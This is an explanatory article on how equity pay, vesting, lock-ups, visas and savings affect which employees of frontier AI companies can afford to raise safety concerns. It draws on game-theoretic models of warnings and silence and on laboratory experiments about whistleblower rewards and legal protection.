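# Financial security and who can afford to raise safety concerns inside AI companies

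## What an employee stands to lose by speaking up

Employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence sometimes believe that their employer is doing something dangerous. Some tell a manager, a regulator, a journalist or the public, and others keep quiet. An employee who speaks up can lose their job, a large holding of company shares, their professional reputation and, if they are a foreign worker, the right to stay in the country. People differ widely in how well they could bear these losses, so those who speak up are unlikely to be a random sample of those who have concerns. Outsiders have to allow for this selection when they interpret a warning or the lack of one.

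Most of the research on selection comes from older industries such as finance, aviation and health care. It includes laboratory experiments, employee surveys, searches of company records, and natural experiments, which compare people affected by an outside change, such as a new law, with similar people who were not. The evidence from AI companies is more recent and consists largely of individual cases.

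### Whistleblowing, public dissent and internal objection

A whistleblower is an insider who reports specific wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. An engineer who tells a government agency or her company's board that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run is a whistleblower. A dissenter objects to the employer's direction, whether or not they disclose any wrongdoing. Dissent can be public, such as signing an open letter that calls for slower AI development, or internal, such as making the same argument in a staff meeting.

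One person may do all of these in turn, starting with a question in a meeting and ending a year later with a report to a regulator. The label still matters because the law tends to protect reports of illegal conduct better than opinions about strategy, and much of what worries people at AI companies is legal.

Employees are valuable sources because they work inside the company. Outside evaluators test the models that a company gives them, usually for a limited time and on terms the company has agreed to. Regulators depend heavily on what companies file. Neither is normally present when a team decides whether a bad test result should delay a release, and neither can review results that nobody recorded. Staff also work with models months before the public does. But companies restrict information for security reasons, so even a sincere employee can be wrong. A researcher may know one training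 run in detail but nothing about the safeguards another team has built around the model.

### The possible losses

Retaliation is any penalty an employer imposes because someone spoke up. Dismissal is the most obvious form. An employer can also leave a person out of meetings, move them to a dull project or pass them over for the next grant of shares, and these milder penalties are harder to prove.

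A dismissed employee first loses their salary. How much that hurts depends on their outside option, the best position they could take instead. Speaking up may also bring legal costs. A careful employee pays a lawyer before saying anything, and a dispute over a dismissal can last years against an employer with far more money.

Employees who speak up also risk a bad reference, and in a small field an employer's account of why someone left can reach many of the people who might hire them. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how, in January 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab dismissed a co-founder and, according to the publication Core Memory, told its staff that the reason was "unethical conduct". OpenAI hired him at once. One of its executives told her staff that OpenAI did not share the concerns, and that the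 dismissal came two days after he had said he was considering leaving. The dispute, as reported, did not involve a safety warning. But the co-founder had a rival employer ready to vouch for him, and a junior researcher accused of the same thing might not.

Having someone to vouch for you is a form of social capital, meaning the connections and standing that bring a person advice, legal help, job offers or a hearing. Speaking up can deplete that capital. Colleagues are often friends, and at a company that pays in shares, they also have a financial stake in its reputation.

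For some foreign workers, the right to live in the country also depends on the job. The H-1B, a US visa for skilled workers, requires a sponsoring employer, so a worker who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

Finally, there are the shares. At the most successful AI companies they now outweigh everything else on the list that has a price.

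### How frontier AI companies pay their staff

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, pay partly in cash and partly in their own stock. The cash is high by ordinary standards. Kahn and Goldman reported packages in the high six and seven figures for top researchers at companies such as Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Stock grants come in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, which the employee receives after meeting certain conditions, mainly staying in the job. Both normally have a vesting schedule, which sets when the promised shares become the employee's own. Many schedules have a cliff, a minimum time in the job before any shares vest.

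US technology companies commonly vest stock grants over four years, with a one-year cliff. An employee granted 48,000 shares on those terms would get none if they left after eleven months. At twelve months they would get 12,000 shares, and then another 1,000 each month. Terms vary, and competition for researchers has shortened some vesting schedules. Kahn and Goldman noted that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers accelerated schedules that let them turn stock into cash, in some cases within months.

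Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they have no open market and staff usually need the company's consent to sell. Before a stock market listing, the main way to sell is a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees may sell some of their shares. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

OpenAI, which is still private, has held three large sales of employee shares. It brought in outside investors for the first two, which came to $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, the latter at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

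Anthropic planned an employee share sale of $5 billion to $6 billion in early 2026, with outside investors as the buyers. Only current and former employees with at least a year at the company could sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026). 金融界 reported that staff sold less than the investors had wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after a listing. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total cashed out by staff of the two companies at US$14 billion by June, before OpenAI's August sale.

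Until OpenAI goes public, its staff depend mainly on share sales that the company arranges. OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush to go public, as Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, and it has lowered the target valuation for its current fundraising to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

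Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the combined stock of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), traced that average to two totals in the company's final prospectus, 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, but noted that the prospectus doesn't break them down by employee. The $232 billion also doesn't account for taxes or the cost of exercising the options, which is about $5.2 billion at an average price of $2.91 a share.

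Estimates of the distribution suggest a much lower typical figure. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If those 2,800 all still work there, they are about half the staff, which would put the median holding near $10 million. These model-based estimates cover total holdings, so they don't show what the company grants a new hire.

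The amount of this stock that still depends on keeping the job matters more to an employee deciding whether to speak up. EconoTimes noted that none of the restricted stock units in the prospectus total had met their length-of-service condition on the day of the listing. At the offer price, those units were worth about $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee if divided evenly, which they certainly are not. Under ordinary terms, an employee who leaves forfeits any unvested stock. Some of the options are probably unvested too, which would increase the amount employees could lose.

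Even when their stock has vested, employees usually can't sell all of it as soon as the company goes public, because insiders agree to a lock-up, a period in which sales are restricted. According to Fore, Anthropic's employees, except its founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) describes further releases over the next year.

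Employees who wait to sell their shares also risk a fall in the price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, ended their first day at $97.17 and stood at $88.30 a day later. Pau wrote in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that a sharp fall in the share price hurt employees who had held on to their shares at Cerebras, a chip company that had gone public six months before Anthropic.

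### Two employees on the same team

In this invented example, two researchers on the same safety team believe their company is about to release a model it has not tested properly. The company went public last month and its shares trade at $80. Under a lock-up, staff can currently sell only a tenth of their vested shares.

Elena joined eight months ago on an H-1B visa. She has $50,000 in savings and a grant of 48,000 restricted stock units with a one-year cliff. Martin is a citizen who has been there for six years. He sold shares in two tender offers and has $5 million left after tax. He also has 150,000 vested shares and 30,000 unvested shares from a newer grant.

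| If dismissed tomorrow | Elena | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Loses $350,000 a year and has savings for a few months | Loses $450,000 a year and could retire |
| Unvested shares | Loses all 48,000, worth $3.84 million | Loses 30,000, worth $2.4 million |
| Vested shares | Has none | Keeps 150,000, worth $12 million, most of them still locked up |
| Legal costs | A long dispute would exhaust her savings | Can pay from savings |
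| References and future work | Needs a new employer within weeks and has few contacts outside the team | Can wait, and knows people across the industry |
| Friendships | Loses a few new ones | Risks most of his circle, who still work there and hold its shares |
| Residence | Must find a sponsor, change status or leave the country | Unaffected |

The two stock losses are similar in dollars, but Elena loses nearly 99% of her combined savings and stock, while Martin loses about 12% of his. In four months Elena would reach the vesting cliff and own 12,000 shares worth $960,000, so she has a strong reason to delay a warning that may be urgent.

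Martin faces a risk that Elena doesn't. If his warning became public and the share price fell by 10%, the stock he already owns would lose $1.2 million in value, whether or not the company dismissed him. His friends would also lose money, and they would know to blame him.

If Elena spoke anyway, her warning would be a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would not accept the losses that come with it. Listeners would have good reason to think she meant it, but less reason to think she was right.

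High pay can make it easier or harder for an employee to speak up, and an outsider can't tell which from the size of the package alone. Savings pay for lawyers and a long job search, while money the employer has only promised is a reason to stay on good terms. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asked how sudden wealth would affect that company's workforce. Employees who are rich enough to leave can also afford to raise concerns.

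Leaving a company can put even vested equity at risk. Suppose Martin's company were still private, and instead of 150,000 vested shares he had vested options to buy that many at $3 each. Many option plans give a departing employee about three months to buy the shares or lose them. Martin would need $450,000 to buy them and could owe tax on a paper gain of more than $11 million, without being able to sell any of the shares to raise the money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork also put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company.

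Some employees choose to keep their money tied to the company. The Anthropic employees who passed up the tender offer in early 2026 could have sold shares for cash but stayed invested. Employees who are most optimistic about a company's prospects have the most reason to keep their shares, and they may also be the least inclined to think the company dangerous. The amount of stock an employer can take away also changes over time, falling as shares vest and rising with each new grant.

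## Theories of who speaks and what a warning tells the listener

An employee with a concern has to weigh what a warning might achieve against what it might cost. In its simplest form the choice is an inequality. A person speaks when

G + R > p × C

G is the good the person expects the warning to do, allowing for the chance that nobody acts on it. R is any reward, p is the chance of retaliation, and C is how much the retaliation would hurt the person. The same loss in dollars can therefore mean a larger C for one person than for another.

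Employers and regulators can silence people without threats. If they ignore most reports, G falls and fewer people bother to speak. G also falls when an employee expects a colleague to speak. If thirty people have seen the same worrying test result, each may be waiting for one of the others to report it. Hirschman (1974), revisiting his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in an article of the same title, observed that apparent apathy about a public issue often hides considerable interest and the hope that someone else will make the effort.

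The reward for speaking up need not be money. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) assume in *Whistleblower Protection* that employees feel some discomfort when misconduct stays hidden, so reporting it brings relief. Hirschman went further and argued that working for a public cause can be so satisfying that the burden becomes a benefit. He expected this mainly where the public interest is at stake. For example, drivers who dislike a car's design buy another make, but they complain about safety problems. If he was right, a purely financial calculation will underestimate how many people speak up about danger.

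### Wealth as a cushion and as a reason for silence

A common way to model felt cost is logarithmic utility, which assumes that equal percentage changes in wealth feel equally large. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds as much satisfaction as going from $10 million to $20 million. The felt cost of a loss is the natural logarithm of the fraction of wealth that remains, without the minus sign.

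Suppose two employees would each lose $2 million if their employer retaliated. One is worth $2.5 million and would keep $500,000, or 20%. The other is worth $20 million and would keep $18 million, or 90%.

- ln 0.2 = −1.61, a felt cost of 1.61
- ln 0.9 = −0.105, a felt cost of 0.105

The same $2 million matters about 15 times as much to the first employee. Suppose both employees value the good done by speaking, plus any reward, at 0.2 on this scale. The richer one would speak even if retaliation were certain, because 0.2 is more than 0.105. The first employee would speak only if the chance of retaliation were below about 12%, which is 0.2 divided by 1.61.

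The figure of 15 depends heavily on the assumptions, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. A young researcher may have little saved but many well-paid years ahead. If both employees could also count on $5 million of future earnings that retaliation would not touch, the fractions would become 5.5/7.5 and 23/25, and the ratio would fall below 4. The shape of the utility curve matters even more. If every lost dollar hurt equally at any level of wealth, the ratio would be 1. If utility were minus one divided by wealth, a standard choice for more cautious people, the ratio would be 288.

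As Martin's case showed, wealth protects a person in this way only if speaking up leaves it intact. Suppose two employees are each worth $20 million, one with everything in a broad stock market fund and the other with $18 million in the employer's shares. Both would lose $2 million if dismissed. If a public warning also cut the share price by 10%, the second would lose another $1.8 million and end up with $16.2 million. The second employee's felt cost would then be 0.21 (from ln 0.81), twice the first employee's.

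Because the loss on the shares doesn't depend on retaliation, the inequality needs another term:

G + R > p × C + S

S is the felt cost of the expected fall in the value of the employee's own shares. It tends to grow with G, because a warning that leads a regulator to delay a product does more good than an ignored one and probably also lowers the share price more. Staff with large holdings therefore have a reason to prefer a confidential report to a public one. They may also find it harder to pay a lawyer if a lock-up stops them from selling.

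### Inferring a hazard from warnings and silence

An outsider sees only who speaks. To see what that reveals, suppose a company has 100 employees. Five are alarmed whatever the facts, and another 35 become alarmed only if there is a real hazard, so 40 employees are alarmed if the hazard is real and five if it isn't. Each alarmed employee has the same independent chance of being able to afford to speak, and those who can afford to speak do.

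The outsider starts with some odds that the hazard is real. To update them by Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed events if the hazard is real divided by their probability if it isn't.

If each alarmed person has a 10% chance of being able to afford to speak, the chance that all 40 stay silent is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the chance of at least one warning. The same steps with a 1% probability give the second row.

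| Chance that each alarmed person can afford to speak | At least one warning if the hazard is real | At least one warning if there is no hazard | A warning multiplies the odds by | Total silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41.0% | 98.5 / 41.0 = 2.4 | 1.5 / 59.0 = 0.025 |
| 1% | 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33.1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% | 33.1 / 4.9 = 6.8 | 66.9 / 95.1 = 0.70 |

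Suppose the outsider initially thinks a hazard has a 20% chance of being real. In the first company, a warning raises that to 38% and silence cuts it to 0.6%. In the second, where speaking is harder, a warning raises it to 63%, but silence only cuts it to 15% because people might stay quiet even if the hazard were real.

An outsider who counts warnings does better when speaking up is easy, even though each warning is then less informative. If the chance of speaking up is 10%, a real hazard would produce four warnings on average, so a single warning lowers the odds of a real hazard, multiplying them by 0.2. Two warnings multiply the odds by about 2, and three by about 25. An outsider who reacted only to three or more would catch 78% of real hazards and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If the chance of speaking up is 1%, an outsider who reacted to any warning would catch only 33%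 of real hazards and raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

These results assume that the people who can afford to speak are a random sample of those who are alarmed. If only the five who are always alarmed can afford it, and each has a 10% chance of speaking, the chance of at least one warning is 41% whether or not the hazard is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and neither a warning nor silence carries any information about the hazard.

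Something similar could happen at a real company. Employees who distrusted their employer from the start may have sold shares at every opportunity and kept in touch with outside critics. Those only recently alarmed by new evidence may still have most of their money in the company. If the five can afford to speak with probability 10% and the other 35 with probability 1%, a warning multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by only 1.4. If the five could not speak at all, a single warning would prove that the hazard is real. A warning from someone who used to defend the company is therefore stronger evidence than the same warning from a long-standing critic.

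Warnings also usually aren't independent. Three colleagues who rely on the same mistaken analysis provide little more evidence than one. People also watch one another before deciding whether to speak up. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who may harm several people, each of whom decides whether to report it. Each is more willing to report if the others are likely to. But an offender who faces a severe punishment has a reason to stop at one victim, so someone who has been harmed should expect fewer others to have anything to report. Together, these two effects can make reports almost worthless as evidence and leave offences common. One remedy in the model is a lighter punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) adds the risk of retaliation against witnesses and finds the same problem when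 a court pools the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

A dangerous AI model differs from this case because many employees can observe the same hazard, so one person's alarm makes a colleague's more likely. But employees still have a motive to wait for others, so warnings may arrive in a cluster or not at all. The factor of 25 for three warnings would then be too high for three that appear in the same week.

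Making it safer to speak can also change who does it. In a model that Mechtenberg and colleagues built and tested in the laboratory, an employer wants to dismiss its less productive workers. If the law protects anyone who files a report, those workers have a reason to file one even when nothing is wrong. Prosecutors know this, so they find each report less persuasive. The model predicts that if protection depended on an investigation confirming the report, employees would report all real misconduct and make no false claims. But they would then have to trust the investigators to find the evidence.

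How readily a regulator should act also depends on why people report. Heyes and Kapur (2008), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, compare several motives, including conscience, concern for society and a grudge against the employer. They conclude that regulators should not in general pursue every complaint, even if pursuing one costs nothing. One possible reason is that someone who wants to hurt an employer has more to gain from complaining if every complaint is investigated.

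### Sacrifice as evidence of sincerity

If people could profit from raising a false alarm, listeners need a way to tell which warnings are sincere. The theory of costly signalling began with a similar problem in hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which employers can't observe how productive an applicant is. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. An amount of education, y, costs the first group y and the second group y/2, in money and effort.

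Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs y* for less productive workers and y*/2 for more productive ones. Less productive workers will not get the education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though the education in this example teaches nothing useful. The groups separate because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart.

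Speaking up can separate sincere employees from insincere ones in the same way. Spence counted psychic costs as well as money, and a sincere person would feel guilty about staying silent. Speaking up is therefore a smaller overall sacrifice for them than for someone who doesn't believe the warning. If an employee gives up $2 million to give a warning that could bring in perhaps $300,000 in speaking fees, few people would suspect them of doing it for the money. A job offer from a rival would weaken that evidence. Great wealth would too, because by the earlier calculation, $2 million is a far smaller sacrifice for someone with $20 million than for someone with $2.5 million.

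Elena's sacrifice would have been weaker evidence that she was right than that she was sincere because, as Spence's article notes, the cost of a signal may vary with one ability and not with another. A researcher who has misread a test result sacrifices as much by speaking as an equally convinced researcher who has read it correctly.

Employees' beliefs about the future also affect how much they expect to lose by speaking up. Suppose an employee would forfeit $2 million of shares that vest in four equal yearly parts. If she sees a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would make money useless, the shares are worth about $1.95 million to her, before any other discounting. At a 20% chance each year, their expected value is $1.18 million, and at 50% it is $0.47 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, expected AI to transform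 the world within years.

By Spence's condition, this makes the sacrifice better evidence of what the employee believes, because it costs less to people who hold the belief. But it is weak evidence of where the belief came from. An employee who expected catastrophe from the first day at the company gives up the same discounted sum as one who changed their mind last month after seeing a test result. To tell them apart, an outsider needs other evidence, such as documents, results that someone else can check, or a record of what the person thought before.

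### Why few complaints may mean effective threats

Many warnings from inside a company are hard to verify, and the company can punish the people who give them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model this situation in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* as a game with three players. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to intervene against an agent who misbehaves, and relies on messages from a monitor, the potential whistleblower. The agent sees any intervention but not the messages, and can threaten the monitor with retaliation if the principal intervenes.

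If a regulator inspects a company only after an employee complains, managers know from any inspection that someone complained. They can threaten to punish the likely source after any inspection, and if the threat works, they never have to carry it out. The regulator then receives no complaints and makes no inspections, because its policy of inspecting only after complaints let managers deter them.

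The model's solution is to make the regulator's actions less revealing. Suppose the regulator inspects 60% of companies with a complaint and 30% of those without one. If 20 companies in 100 have a complaint, it inspects 12 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80, so only a third of its inspections follow a complaint. A company that punished staff after every inspection would often punish people who had kept quiet, and each time it would risk lawsuits and the loss of good employees, which makes the threat harder to maintain.

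To protect complainants this way, the regulator has to make some inspections that nobody asked for and leave 40% of complaints without one. An employee's complaint also does less good on average, because it raises the chance of an inspection by 30 percentage points instead of 100. Random inspections protect an employee only if many other people could also have been the source. If only four people know about a particular test result and an inspector asks for it by name, the company can narrow the suspects to those four.

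Employees who raise no complaints may have nothing to report, or they may be too frightened to speak. A company with something to hide also has more reason to frighten them. In the earlier example of 100 employees, if managers intimidate staff only when the hazard is real, each of the 40 alarmed employees might speak with probability 0.1%, while each of the five alarmed employees at a safe company might speak with probability 10%. The chance that nobody speaks would then be 96% with a hazard and 59% without one, so silence would multiply the odds of a hazard by 1.6. A warning would lower those odds, because it would be evidence that managers are not intimidating staff.

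These numbers are extreme, but they show why an outsider can't rank companies by their number of complaints. Changes over time are also ambiguous. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that if complaints stay level after a new protection law, the law may have failed to encourage anyone to report, or it may have made staff so willing to report that employers misbehave less.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a regulator can evaluate its policies using reports it can't verify, as long as it designs those policies expecting people to change what they report in response to them.

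### Employees who leave quietly

An employee who is unhappy with a company can also resign. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, describes exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. People can do both by resigning and publishing their reasons, but many leave without speaking up.

Outsiders learn very little from a quiet exit. Hirschman's 1974 article contrasts the detail that voice provides with the "bareness and blankness" of silent exit. Sometimes exit doesn't even reveal that people are unhappy. Hirschman describes customers who move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, so each company gains customers as quickly as it loses them. Researchers who move between rival AI companies could produce the same pattern, keeping every company's headcount steady even though its staff are worried.

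Suppose that in a year 30% of alarmed employees leave the imaginary company and 10% of everyone else does. If there is a real hazard, 12 of the 40 alarmed employees and six of the other 60 would leave, 18 in total. If there isn't, the expected total would be 11. An outsider who knew how many people usually leave might notice the seven extra departures, but a rival's hiring drive or a stock market listing could easily cause as many.

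Departures also make later silence harder to interpret. If those 12 leave quietly and their replacements notice nothing, only 28 alarmed people remain to give a warning the following year. Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) that voice suffers badly when an organisation's most valuable members leave. He had seen this in Nigeria's railways, where the customers who cared most about quality went elsewhere. The railways lost the people most likely to complain and were not forced to improve.

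Conversely, people who can't leave may speak up more. Hirschman's article cites a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status to respond to neighbourhood problems with voice. He attributed this to segregated housing, which made it harder for them to move. An employee whose visa depends on the job also has few ways to leave but, unlike a city's residents, can be dismissed. Being unable to leave therefore gives the employee more reason to speak up but also makes doing so riskier.

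People who leave an organisation quietly may still speak out later. James Mattis resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, then avoided criticising him publicly until June 2020, when he condemned the treatment of protesters. Adelman's *Listen Closely* credits that statement with encouraging other establishment figures to speak. Former employees of a company have already given up their salary and unvested shares, so they have less to lose than when they worked there. But they may still hold vested shares, need a reference or be bound by a non-disparagement agreement.

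## Laboratory experiments on rewards, protection and company stock

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the reward and possible loss for reporting misconduct, assign people to different conditions at random and count who reports. Because assignment is random, differences in reporting between large enough groups are unlikely to come from differences in character or savings. Researchers also see the misconduct that nobody reports, which company records usually miss. But participants are often students, and they risk a few dollars rather than their careers.

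### Rewards and public approval

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara into small firms and a "public". Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems for shared pay to build some loyalty among them. The employees then did sums that earned money for themselves and for a firm fund, which the three later divided. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. Each employee could gain up to $3 if the manager broke the law.

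Before learning what the manager had done, employees said whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and returned no money to the public. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the offence cost them money, and whether they could send a whistleblower a happy, neutral or unhappy face. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

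| Situation of the public | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its loss, cannot send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of its loss, can send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its loss, cannot send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its loss, can send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. In the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond, the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive there, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each figure comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

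Expecting to be judged had a less consistent effect. It raised reporting from 21% to 57% when the public knew about the harm and the employee would receive a reward. When the public didn't know, it seemed to lower reporting by about 15 points, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. Employees may have expected people who felt unharmed to see them as disloyal. If so, they were mostly wrong, because about three-quarters of the unaware public chose a happy face and only about one in twenty chose an unhappy one. People who warn about an AI hazard that has not yet hurt anyone face a similar audience and may also overestimate its hostility.

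In an earlier version of the paper, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) reported that only left-leaning students responded to the prospect of approval or disapproval. A repeat of the experiment at a more right-leaning university supported that finding. Publicity could therefore change which employees speak as well as how many. Loyalty also mattered, as employees were less likely to report if their team had done well relative to their own performance in the opening tasks and they therefore owed more of their earnings to colleagues.

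Between 9% and 23% of employees were willing to report at a loss. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, studied such people more closely by letting student employees report, again at a cost to themselves, a manager who kept money meant for charity. According to Butler and colleagues, those who reported tended to be more altruistic and more concerned about ethics, so they were selected by motive rather than by judgement.

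Other experiments suggest that a reward can also change how people think about reporting. NC State University (2015) described a study in which people became more likely to report a fraud when the reward increased, but only if the researchers had offered them money at the start. Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that the first offer had turned reporting into an economic decision, and warned that employees who find a reward too small may not report at all. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards, which benefit others rather than the whistleblower, raised the likelihood of reporting and were no less motivating than cash.

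The Santa Barbara experiment can't show whether rewards attract false reports. A report took effect only if the manager had broken the law, so nobody could accuse an innocent manager. It also can't show whether rewards deter misconduct, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law.

### Legal protection and unfounded reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested their model of whistleblower protection in an experiment that allowed false reports. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, for sessions of 30 rounds. In each round, participants played in groups of four, with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who could only suffer harm. They earned €1 for every 15 points they scored in three randomly chosen rounds.

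An employer who misbehaved gained 50 points but paid a fine of 60 if the prosecutor found out. The third party lost 70 points from the misconduct, or 50 if it was discovered. The employee earned a wage of 40 points, or nothing if dismissed. Half the employees were productive and brought the employer 80 points, while the unproductive half brought 30. A replacement would bring 70, so an employer gained from a dismissal only if the employee was unproductive.

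The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had filed a report. The prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer or failing to investigate a guilty one, and 10 points for investigating a guilty employer.

Without legal protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who kept quiet. Dismissing a productive employee cost the employer 10 points, so some employers accepted a loss to punish a whistleblower. Employers dismissed nearly all the unproductive employees whether they reported or not.

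The researchers then compared several rules for protecting employees from dismissal. In the next table, the first percentage in each pair is the share of employees who reported real misconduct, and the second is the share who reported misconduct when there was none.

| Who gets protection | Unproductive employees | Productive employees | A report multiplies the odds of misconduct by | Share of reports that prosecutors investigated |
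|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 23% | 64% / 14% | 3.8 | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 97% / 81% | 89% / 38% | 1.6 | 65% |
| Anyone whose report leads to an investigation | 90% / 72% | 81% / 27% | 1.7 | 79% |
| Anyone whose report an investigation confirms | 92% / 19% | 80% / 5% | 7.2 | 79% |

The odds column applies the likelihood ratio from the theory of warnings to an equal mix of the two kinds of employee. For example, if anyone who reports gets protection, on average 93% of employees report real misconduct and 59.5% file a report when there has been no misconduct, so the ratio is 93 divided by 59.5, or 1.6.

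Protecting everyone who reported brought out more true reports and many more unfounded ones, so the share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%. Prosecutors noticed and became less willing to investigate. Although more employees reported real misconduct, the rates in the experiment imply that a guilty employer's chance of facing an investigation fell from about 71% to 62%. Protection also did not make employers behave any better.

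However, silence became stronger evidence that no misconduct had occurred. Without protection, learning that an employee had stayed silent lowered the odds of misconduct to 37% of their previous level. When anyone who reported was safe from dismissal, it lowered them to 17%, because few employees who knew of misconduct still kept quiet.

Most of the unfounded reports came from unproductive employees, who expected to lose their jobs. Under the rule that protected anyone who reported, a report from an unproductive employee raised the odds that misconduct had occurred by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2.3 for a report from a productive employee. But unproductive employees were also the most likely to report real misconduct, so a prosecutor who ignored them would have missed many true reports. Of the 44 productive employees whom the researchers observed with an innocent employer, ten always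 filed an unfounded report and 16 never did. The ten were more averse to risk on average, and may have wanted insurance against a dismissal that almost never happened.

Protecting employees only if an investigation confirmed their report removed most of this problem. Employees filed fewer unfounded reports than they did with no protection, and they still reported most real misconduct. Employers of unproductive staff misbehaved in 20% of rounds, compared with 39% when any report brought protection. When every investigation took 10 points from the employer, to represent damage to its reputation, employees filed about as many unfounded reports as before.

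A dismissed employee lost at most €2.67 in a round, and only one round in ten counted. The employees also knew whether their reports were true, so the unfounded ones were deliberate. At a real company, some unfounded reports would be honest mistakes, and lying to a real prosecutor about a named employer would probably trouble more people than lying did in the Hamburg experiment.

Protection also does little for an employee who expects the report to achieve nothing. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of internal reporting systems. Punishment for misconduct in the test was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice, and the researchers warn that systems like this may backfire.

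### Company stock

Researchers who study stock pay describe a hypothetical situation and ask people what they would do, because they cannot give students in a laboratory millions of dollars in shares and threaten to take them away.

In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared restricted stock, which a manager cannot yet sell, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when a large reward for reporting was available, but without such a reward it could discourage them.

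Rose and colleagues point out that managers with unrestricted stock can sell before anyone reports a problem and the price falls, so they have a reason to keep quiet at least until they have sold. Managers with restricted stock can't sell first, so a report costs them money unless a reward makes up for it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created large rewards in the US for people who report securities violations. But much of what worries staff at AI companies doesn't violate securities law, so their position is closer to that of the managers who had restricted stock and no reward. Staff with vested shares are in a similar position during a lock-up, when they can't sell.

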